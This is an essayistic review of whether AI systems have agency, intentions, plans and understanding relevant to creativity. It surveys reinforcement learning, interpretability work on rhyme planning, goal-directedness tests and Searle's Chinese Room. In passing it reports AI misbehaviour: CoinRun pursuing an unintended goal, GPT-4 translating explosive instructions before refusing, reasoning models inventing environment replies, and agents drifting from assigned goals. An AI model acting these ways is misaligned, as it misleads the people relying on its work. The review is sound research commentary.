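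Butlin thinks AlexNet isn't an agent because its learning took no account of *instrumental value*, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. Labelling one picture "panda" has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs do affect the situations it meets, and it learns to exploit this.

Suppose a game offers a coin worth 1 point, after which it ends, or a door worth nothing that leads to a room with 10 points in it. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, the program corrects its estimate in the direction of this error:

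R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ discounts later rewards. If the program has already learned that the room is worth 10, its estimate for the door is still 0 and γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Repeated corrections bring the estimate for the door close to 9, and the program starts to pass up the coin and open the door because of what that leads to.

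In the first phase of a language model's training, the next token in the text is the same whatever the model predicted, so the model can't learn to choose a word for what it makes possible later. A poet may have ended a line on "moon" because many words rhyme with it, and the model learns to produce such endings by imitating her. Butlin concludes that models with only this training are not agents.

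Butlin applies the same reasoning to a system trained to copy a reinforcement learner move for move. He says only the original is an agent, because agency depends on how a system came to behave as it does. This will seem wrong to anyone who thinks that if two systems work identically, either both are agents or neither is. Experiments on planning are also relevant, because a model that predicts the work of people who plan may come to represent where a line is going. Butlin replies that looking ahead only to predict the next word better would still not be agency.

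Most chatbots have since had reinforcement learning as well, and whether this training meets Butlin's condition depends on what we count as an output. If each token is an output, the training meets it, because every token changes the input for later ones and the score depends on the whole answer. But if the whole answer is a single output, the training looks more like learning which of several slot machines pays best. Butlin says systems built for that problem are generally not agents, because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation for the next pull. Training an LLM agent over many rounds with tools fits his condition better, because the agent's outputs change what the tools send back.

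Butlin's account also offers a reply to the argument from derived purpose. Natural selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood, although nobody intended it, and he argues that learning can likewise give a whole system goals. Designers choose the reward, but the goal belongs to the system because its own history of learning produced it. Butlin goes further in a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), arguing that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons. Dung thinks this is too generous, since philosophers usually expect someone who acts for a reason to be able to reflect on that reason and accept or reject it.

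### Acting for a purpose without intentions

All these replies lower the standard for having a goal, and a critic may say that creative production needs intentions in the full human sense. Helliwell (2024), in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, sets out the critic's argument that creativity requires agency, agency requires intentional action, and intentional action requires mental states, which machines seem to lack. She rejects the claim that agency requires intentional action. In her view, philosophers' reasons for including agency in creativity support only a minimal, "teleological" kind, in which goals explain what a system does.

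Gaut's example of the spilled paint supports her view. We can explain why the person who tripped deserves no credit without a theory of intention, because it is enough to say that their movements weren't directed at making a picture.

A weak reading of purpose may cover trees, which grow towards the light and so may have minimal goals, but which Gaut refuses to call creative. The condition of purpose doesn't have to exclude trees by itself, because it is only one of his four conditions, and a tree that met it would still fail on understanding and judgement. This is a good reason to accept the weak reading when asking about flair, as long as nobody then treats purpose as proof of the other three conditions.

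### A test for intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that can apply to machines. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative action would have been no worse for the agent, had that alternative been certain to produce the same outcome. For example, when Alice waters her plants, she intends to make them grow, because not watering them would be no worse for her if they were certain to grow anyway.

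The definition separates aims from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He values the payout at 100 and the garage at 40, and he doesn't care about the car.

| What is guaranteed anyway | Value to Bob of burning | Value to Bob of not burning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 0 |
| The payout | 60 | 100 |
| The destruction of the car | 60 | 0 |

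Bob intended to get the payout, because if it were guaranteed, not burning the car would be at least as good as burning it. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because burning it would still be better even if it were certain to be destroyed anyway.

In symbols, let π be the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, let π̂ be some other policy it could have followed, and let U be the total value of the result to the agent. The central condition is:

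E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U(Y_π|W)]

The left side is the value the agent expects from π. The right side is the value it expects from π̂ if, in the circumstances W, the outcomes in a set Y are fixed as they would have been under π. The agent intended an outcome if the outcome is in a set Y that satisfies the condition, the actual circumstances are in W, and no smaller Y or W would satisfy it. Guaranteeing both the payout and the destroyed car would also make not burning better for Bob, but guaranteeing the payout alone is enough, so the car's destruction isn't in Y. Restricting W excludes outcomes that the agent got by luck. If a video app's user falls asleep with the app running, the app gets its viewing time whatever it recommends, so it didn't intend that result.

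These expectations depend on the agent's beliefs, which are hard to determine from a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test, in which they fix the outcome and see whether the system acts differently. They prove that this test agrees with the belief-based definition for a system that always acts optimally and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

In one test of intention, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was given the goal of making the user say "banana". Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's message already contained "banana", but continued when the user suggested an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" and not "apple".

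Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Under the test, this change implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the text with explosives until the user named one, or that naming it may have made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful. In these trials, they could guarantee an outcome only by adding words to the prompt, and those words can change a model's output for other reasons.

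The same test applies to the claim that designers supply AI systems' goals. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ran past it to the right-hand end. Its designers wanted it to get the coin, but it pursued a different goal, which neither they nor the program had chosen. Popa could call this a failure of design, but that would identify who should fix the program without explaining what it was aiming at.

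Passing the test also does not show that an aim is the system's own. GPT-4 got its goal about bananas from the prompt. The definition can support the claim that a goal steered the output, and a goal supplied by someone else can be enough for purposeful work, as it is for a painter working on commission.

### Self-maintenance, motivation and learning

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that none of this is enough for autonomous agency. They say a language model fails one condition because it isn't the product of its own activity, or even directly affected by it, and another because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. In their view it also partly fails a third, because it isn't the origin and sustained source of its exchanges with its surroundings. Unlike a bacterium, which dies if it fails to find food, a model isn't harmed by generating bad sonnets.

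Popa uses an earlier definition of minimal agency that Barandiaran helped to write, which requires a distinct system that does something by itself according to a goal or norm. She counts AI systems as minimal agents because she allows people to supply the norm. Barandiaran and Almendros require the system to generate the norm itself, so they exclude language models. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and describe its tasks as structured by purposes without being purposeful.

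Their argument is more convincing about agency in general than about agency in producing something. A poet who neglects her health can still write a sonnet on purpose, even if the sonnet does nothing to keep her alive. A robot that recharged and repaired itself would come closer to maintaining itself, but that wouldn't show that it wrote sonnets on purpose.

Franceschelli and Musolesi make a related objection that applies more directly to creative work. They argue that LLM agents can make creative products but lack key aspects of the creative process, including intrinsic motivation and continual learning. Intrinsic motivation is doing something for its own sake, as when a child draws all afternoon without being asked. If developers rewarded a model for novelty or surprise, a critic would reply that this aim was borrowed too. That reply again relies on where the aim came from, and children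 also got their curiosity from an outside source, evolution. It matters more whether the model's interest would persist without a request and shape what it did next.

Continual learning is harder to dismiss. In a typical chatbot, the parameters stay fixed after training, so writing one poem doesn't change how the model will write the next. Some LLM agents keep notes between tasks, which can help, but only when the harness puts those notes into the prompt. Butlin thinks that a system can stop learning and remain an agent, because its earlier learning still explains what it does. That seems right for a single poem, because a woman who could no longer form new memories could still write a birthday verse on purpose. But she would find it much harder to spend ten years working out how to write about her father, using each failed attempt to learn what she wanted the next one to do.

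## Evidence that models plan ahead and pursue goals

A poet wants to end a line on "years", so she picks earlier words that lead up to it. If she switches to "tears", she rewrites the lead-up. If an editor forbids the phrase she was going to use, she finds another way to reach "years". This behavior is good evidence that the ending was her goal and not a word she happened to arrive at. Researchers can look for similar evidence in a language model. They can test whether an internal representation of an outcome shapes the steps before it, whether those steps change when they alter the representation, and whether the model finds a new route to the outcome when they block the old one. Such evidence would show that a goal steered the output, whoever supplied the goal.

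The representation is the easiest part to find and to over-interpret. Researchers often look for it with a *probe*, a small program trained to read information, such as a later word, from the network's internal activity. But Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could probably predict many future tokens of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which takes no planning. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that the model may simply be encoding how things in its surroundings are related, or the probe may have learned to compute the answer itself.

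Hanna and Ameisen set two causal conditions for planning. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". If it already represents Austin when it reaches "Texas", and this causes it to produce "Austin" two words later, that is forward planning. It isn't backward planning, because the model would have produced "is" whatever the capital was.

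### The rhyming couplet

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports the best-known experiment on whether models plan ahead. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. To check, they used a second network that breaks the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that each tend to go with one concept or sound. At the line break, before the model had generated any of the second line, features for the rhyming sound of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

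They then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model tended to end the line on "habit" instead. The words before it changed too, giving "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had been promoting the word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. When the researchers suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model became likely to end the line on "green". This change had an effect only at the line break, not at other tokens.

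Finally, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended on the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes but leads sensibly to its last word. Other lead-ups were worse, such as a limerick about a bot that continued "who tried to be helpful and green".

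This is strong evidence of both forward and backward planning in these poems. It is also some evidence that the model can reach the same goal in a different way, since it rhymed with "habit" when "rabbit" was no longer available. But this switch was easy, because "habit" was already active as a candidate.

The 70% figure doesn't measure how often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans when nobody intervenes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some of these features, or the model may sometimes write a line without planning its last word.

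### Replications and failures to replicate

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. The model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for features that pointed to a later word and, when suppressed, changed the next word, changed at least one word in between and removed the later word. They found none. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the model seems to have improvised a good rhyme.

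The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active well before the model wrote that number, and led the model to write a comma and continue the instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test. Across 60 such problems, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

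Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and found signs of planning in all of them. To change a model's rhyme without using features, they averaged its internal activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added 1.5 times the difference at one token of a new poem. In most models, this produced the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed at all.

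The end of the first line is a slightly awkward place to make this change. The rhyme depends on the last word of that line, so altering the model's representation of that word is rather like giving it a different first line, and we would expect the rhyme to change. The words leading up to the rhyme are better evidence of planning. One of the models completed a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

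To measure this, Maar and colleagues took the second lines the models had written, deleted the last word and the first line, and asked the models to supply the missing word. The models chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt now called for a rhyme. So the earlier words in the line must have been leading towards that rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen got a more negative result with a similar test. They steered models in Alibaba's Qwen-3 family towards a new rhyme. The largest they steered, with 14 billion parameters, produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas without steering it rhymed about 60% of the time. But it was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the words that had led up to the old one as after the words written to lead up to the new one. They concluded that the models planned forward but hardly backward. The rhyme typically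 had little influence on how the model began the second line, and the model used the first line to find the sound only near the end.

I would put the difference down mostly to the tests.

Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which may have let it reach the rhyme from almost any lead-up. Maar and colleagues removed every source of the rhyme except the lead-up. In the model they examined most closely, the components carrying the rhyme mattered mainly towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that prepared short phrases such as "in the night". Although the two studies reach different conclusions, both of these results fit a model that prepares for its rhyme a few words ahead. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned further ahead when it rhymed with "rabbit".

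### Planning and model size

Larger models seem to plan more. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word the model hasn't yet produced, "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off its features for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an". In cases where models had failed, multiplying the same features by five made them much better at it.

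The models also chose "is" to match the upcoming number in "there is 1 dog left". This is harder to explain without planning than "an accountant", which might work like one long word, because "there is 1 dog left" isn't a stock phrase. Smaller models could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Size alone doesn't make a model plan ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the output switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, though with only five pairs of poems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. In every other model, including the one with 70 billion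 parameters, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models had the rhyme available at the line break but didn't use it there, so probes alone would have wrongly suggested that they were following a plan.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest, much as Butlin does, that the first phase of training puts little pressure on models to plan, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even after a model has predicted "a". Reinforcement learning on models' own outputs may put more pressure on them to plan.

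### Tests of goal-directedness

A rhyme is a small goal, and the model reaches it within seconds. Other researchers have tested whether models work towards larger goals over many steps. The difficulty is that a model may fail because it can't do the task or because it isn't really trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using all its relevant abilities:

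GD = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

Each result is an average over many attempts. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about 10%. Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm and the model's towers average 16.5 cm, but they would average 17 cm if it measured as well as it could. The score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it measures as well as it can.

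Everitt and colleagues tested each model's ability to measure as a separate task, then simulated the towers it would have built with measurement errors of the size they found. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others, with three to five blocks and 30 runs of each version.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Models did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter. They ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in much the same order when the researchers let a tower fall down and measured how far each model went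 in rebuilding it, which suggests the score measures a real property of the models.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has no goals. Developers also train models to be brief and to finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be weighing one goal against another. The scores are also from models available in early 2025. Everitt and colleagues tried reasoning models too, but these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

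Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on finding its way through a grid of walls to a goal square. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and more like mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to where the goal was and not to some familiar pattern on the page. Arghal and colleagues then added keys:

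| Grid | What the key was for | Picked up the key | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door on the route | Necessary | 100% | 100% |
| No door | Useless | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short routes, a key on one | Useless | 67.3% | 71.4% (75.5% without a key) |

The model always fetched the key when it was necessary, as we would expect of a system that chooses steps to reach a goal. But it also went after the key in the grid with no door to open, where three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. It may have learned from descriptions of games that keys are worth having, and gone after them even when they were useless.

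Arghal and colleagues also used probes to look for the goal inside the model, and recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's, along with several planned moves. The model's activity carried more information about the map and later moves before it wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. This fits well with planning, but as the line breaks in Ma and Rui's poems demonstrate, probes can't show that the model used the map.

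### Success on long tasks

LLM agents now complete far longer tasks than these. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The new tests include tasks that would take people far longer than the original tasks.

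The exact horizons are uncertain because they depend on estimates of how long people take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Finishing a long task takes persistence, but it is weaker evidence of an internal goal than the effect of changing a single feature in a couplet. When an agent repairs a large program, the harness may repeat the instructions at each round, while tests report every error and the model rereads a to-do list it wrote earlier. The repair could succeed because a represented outcome guided the work from the start, or because each step was a sensible response to the latest error message, and the finished program would look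 the same in both cases. In the couplet experiment, the researchers changed one feature, kept the rest the same, and saw which words depended on it. A success rate doesn't include that comparison, but researchers could make it by altering the agent's to-do list halfway through or by suppressing its representation of the finished program.

An agent can also be very persistent when a program keeps reporting its progress, but much less effective when it has to work out what would count as progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

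### Whether the goals last

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that LLM agents don't hold goals steadily enough to be normal agents. The underlying model stores nothing between calls, so any continuity comes from text added back to the prompt. Its outputs are partly random, and small changes in wording can produce very different behaviour. A change in the prompt can also remove a goal altogether.

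Some of this is only weak evidence against models having goals. A model that writes a different birthday sonnet each time may be aiming to write a birthday sonnet every time. It also matters little that a goal disappears when the user withdraws it, since a painter stops work on a portrait when the patron cancels. The evidence against goals is stronger when something irrelevant changes the model's behaviour while the goal stays the same. Results on this are mixed, since GPT-OSS-20B coped with rotated grids but was distracted by useless keys.

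Long runs are a harder test of whether models pursue goals. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal, put them under pressure from competing goals, and followed them over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted further from the original goal when the task required them to keep adapting over a long period. As the text grew, they became more likely to continue patterns already in it.

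Newer models do better, but they can still pick up another agent's drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise the profits of an invented hedge fund, and recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure. When they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted, however, they often continued in the wrong direction. A person who takes over a project may also follow a colleague's mistakes for a while, but we would expect someone committed to the profits to return to the instructions eventually. These models seem to have taken their goal partly from what the earlier agent had been doing in the transcript.

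That is a serious problem for the claim that LLM agents have stable goals of the kind people have. It matters less for writing a sonnet, because the model only has to keep its goal for fourteen lines, or a few hundred tokens.

### Layout in image generation

A diffusion model settles the broad layout of a picture early, while the picture is still mostly noise. The formula for adding noise helps explain why. When a is 0.04, the program multiplies the original picture by 0.2 and the noise by about 0.98. If a pale moon differs from the dark sky by 1, the difference shrinks to 0.2, which the noise in any single pixel easily hides. But if the moon covers 10,000 pixels, their average noise is only about 0.98 / 100, or 0.01. The network can therefore learn to estimate where large objects are even at noise levels that hide small details such as craters. When it generates a picture, it settles large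 objects and then details in roughly that order, and changing the prompt late in the process mostly affects details.

In 2023, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg used probes to study the internal representations of one such system, Stable Diffusion. The probes could identify the main object and the rough depth of the scene at early steps, before a person could make out much in the noisy image. When the researchers altered these representations, the finished picture changed to match, so the network was using them.

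This early layout resembles a painter's preliminary sketch, but it is weaker evidence of a goal than the couplet. "Rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the line, and it changed the words leading up to it. An early layout is already part of the picture, and later steps may only add detail to it. The layout also depends on the random noise the program starts with, so the same prompt can put the moon on the left in one picture and on the right in another. To show that the network was aiming at a moon on the left, researchers would have to move the moon partway through and see whether later steps moved it back.

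## Understanding: the argument that programs cannot have it

A model can steer a line of verse towards "rabbit" without knowing what a rabbit is. Gaut thinks creative work takes some understanding of its subject, and in *The Philosophy of Creativity* he uses this to question whether computers can be creative:

1. Creative activity requires some degree of understanding.
2. Computers cannot understand anything.
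3. So computers cannot be creative.

Gaut himself argues that creative activity requires understanding, using Goodyear's experiments on rubber as an example. For the claim that computers can't understand, he only cites the American philosopher John Searle, and he says only that if computers can't understand, they can't be creative. Someone who rejects Searle's argument can therefore accept everything Gaut defends and still believe that computers can be creative.

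Gaut also makes a narrower point, which Helliwell quotes. If the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was right that people can't reduce everything they understand to rules, then programs built from explicit rules can't explain creativity in every domain. This point doesn't count against language models, because nobody writes rules for a language model to follow when it composes a sonnet.

### The Chinese Room

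*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) was a response to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program could answer "no", although that isn't in the story. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

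Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes and tell him which ones to pass out in response to others. He doesn't know that the people outside are sending in stories and questions, and that they read what he passes out as answers. In time, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand the stories, the questions or his own answers. Since a computer running the same program does only what he does, Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the stories either, not even in the partial way he understands German.

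Searle later put the argument more generally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains. Programs manipulate symbols only by their form, or syntax, whereas minds have thoughts with meaning, or semantics. Syntax alone isn't enough for semantics, so running a program isn't enough for having a mind. The story of the room is meant to support the claim that syntax isn't enough.

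The room could also run a language model. The rulebook would list the model's parameters and tell Searle what to multiply and add, and how to pick each token using a random number. A small model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token, two for each parameter. At one operation a second, Searle would need about 440 years to produce each token. He would need nearly 90,000 years to produce a sonnet of 200 tokens, and he still wouldn't know what kind of text he had written.

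Some critics think this slowness misleads us. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland imagine someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet's waves oscillate far too slowly to be visible. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks Searle has similarly slowed down understanding until we no longer recognise it. This is a good reason to distrust our reaction to the slow room, but it doesn't show that a fast computer understands. Physicists had separate evidence that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

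Searle's conclusion is also narrower than the claim in Gaut's argument. He thinks that brains are machines that understand, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could understand too. He denies only that anything understands *solely* because it runs the right program. To conclude that computers can't understand, we would also have to show that nothing else about them could make them understand. Searle holds that only something with the same causal powers as a brain could understand. He compares asking whether something other than a brain could have those powers to asking whether a chemistry without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But we can test another chemical for photosynthesis because we know what photosynthesis makes. Searle rejects good answers as a test of understanding, and it isn't clear what we should look for in the hardware instead.

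### The whole system and the robot

The most common reply to Searle, the "systems reply", is that the whole system understands Chinese even if he does not. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the notes he makes as he works. Similarly, a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in their brain does.

Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

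But Searle might contain a system that understands Chinese even if he doesn't. The philosopher David Cole points out that Searle says little about the conversation itself. Suppose someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't be true of Searle, and his beliefs and memories won't affect them. If the program also answered questions in Korean, it might give a different life story in that language and deny knowing any Chinese. Cole concludes that if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so Searle's ignorance isn't evidence that nobody does.

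Cole's reply shows a gap in Searle's argument, but it doesn't show that anyone in the room understands Chinese. Searle says that the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is what's in dispute. He adds that if processing information were enough, we would have to say that his stomach understands, since we could describe digestion as processing information too. The comparison seems weak, because nobody can ask a stomach a new question about hamburgers and read off a sensible answer unless the person interpreting the stomach supplies it.

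Other critics concede that a computer shut in a room knows nothing about hamburgers, and propose putting it in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle imagines himself inside the robot's head. He doesn't know that some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, or that the symbols he sends out move the robot's arms. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind of causal link between a robot and the world, and that Searle can't infer from one bad link that no link would work. But Fodor had no account of the right link, so the robot reply assumes, without showing, that such an account is possible.

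Boden (1988), in *Escaping from the Chinese Room*, rejects Searle's views that programs are purely formal and that computer hardware obviously lacks the right causal powers. She also thinks he makes a category mistake when he imagines taking the place of a robot's brain and finds that he understands nothing. She argues that brains make it possible for people to understand English but don't understand it themselves, so Searle's lack of understanding in the brain's role doesn't show that the robot lacks it.

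Boden's argument about form starts from the fact that Searle understands the English rulebook. A computer's instructions also have an effect on the computer, causing it to compare two symbols, store one or print it. She says these effects give any program "a toehold in semantics". The toehold is small, because an instruction that makes a machine print "rabbit" connects the machine to printing and not to rabbits. Moody reports her further argument that a hoverfly's causal links with the world aren't fundamentally different from a computer's. This works against someone who thinks the fly's simple links give its inner states meaning, but anyone who denies that flies grasp meanings can say the same of computers.

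The replies leave Searle without a proof that computers can't understand, so Gaut's conclusion is unsupported. It could still be true, because the replies don't show that any computer does understand.

### The octopus and the parrot

Searle assumes that the computer's answers are perfect. In a later paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only to predict text can't learn what the text means. They predict that language models' answers will eventually go wrong.

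They define meaning as a relation M between expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intentions, and M contains the pairs of expression and intention that go together. For example, M might pair the sentence "Open the window!" with the intention to get somebody to open a window. Understanding an expression means working out the intention from it. Text contains the expressions but not the intentions, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text is enough to learn M.

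In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to send that in response to similar messages. A finds the reply meaningful only because she assumes someone meant something by it. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so its help is useless. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019,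 which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could reply that the web is full of such advice, and that people constantly think of new things to say. They argue that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep up, but this follows only if it learns by memorising. A child who learns to carry can do infinitely many sums without memorising the answers, and an octopus that overheard enough sums might find the same method.

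Text can also carry information about how things in the world are arranged. Suppose the octopus overhears that A's hut is 3 miles from the well and 4 miles from the beach, and that the well and the beach are 5 miles apart. Since 3² + 4² = 5², the lines from the hut to the well and to the beach meet at a right angle. If the octopus has picked up some geometry from other messages, it can work out that a point halfway from the hut to the beach is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, miles from the well, even though nobody sent that figure down the cable. The octopus still couldn't recognise a well if it saw one, or tell whether the beach was north of the hut.

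So the octopus could learn how things are related without learning which things they are. Bender and Koller accept that models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning, and they would probably count the map of the island as one. How much of the meaning is missing depends on the domain. In number theory, the relations between numbers are most of what there is to understand, but understanding a poem about the smell of a father's coat seems to require more than knowing how words are related.

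Bender and Koller's argument also applies to fewer systems than people often assume. They limit it to training on text alone, and accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs. Image generators learn from captioned pictures, so the argument doesn't cover them. They define a program's meaning as the output it gives for each input, and accept that tests listing inputs and outputs could provide part of this meaning to a learner equipped to interpret them. Reinforcement learning on code goes further, because it runs the model's programs and rewards the ones that work. Searle would object that photographs and test results are just more symbols, but this repeats his Chinese room argument, which doesn't depend on how the system learned.

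Bender and Koller's treatment of translation makes their claim hard to test. They say that if a model trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as one trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their claim, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If every success can be explained this way, no performance could count against their view, and it loses its main advantage over Searle's.

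Bender also helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot", in a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. "Stochastic" means involving chance. Lin explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that the phrase was shorthand for a broad critique of the models' size, the sources of their training text and the harms of human-like writing. The claim that models stitch words together without reference to meaning was only one part of this critique. People now often use the phrase as a complete theory of what language models do.

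As a theory, it combines two claims. The first is that models can only repeat and recombine pieces of their training text. Moody treats this as a claim about how well models cope with new problems, which experiments can test. The second is that models don't grasp meaning even when they do cope. Evidence against the first claim doesn't refute the second, because the man in Searle's thought experiment copes perfectly without understanding Chinese.

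Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, develops the idea that A alone makes sense of the octopus's replies. He argues that only people decide whether a model's output is correct and answer for its consequences, and that a more capable model wouldn't change this. On his view, making a real claim means taking a position among people who can challenge you and hold you to it. This may be true of responsibility, but it doesn't support Gaut's argument. Fenoglio treats whether a model understands as a secondary question. Also, a mathematician who never shows anyone her proofs still understands them.

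### What understanding is

Searle doesn't define understanding. He thinks clear cases of it, such as his grasp of English, and of its absence, such as his adding machine, are enough. But the word can mean at least three things, and a computer might have one without the others.

Understanding might be a conscious grasp of meaning. It feels like something to suddenly see why a proof works. Searle's later writings tie understanding closely to consciousness, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that even a robot with a camera would lack the feeling of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we credit toddlers and dogs with understanding some words without first settling what they experience. The feeling is also unreliable, since students often feel they understand a lecture and then find they can't do any of the exercises.

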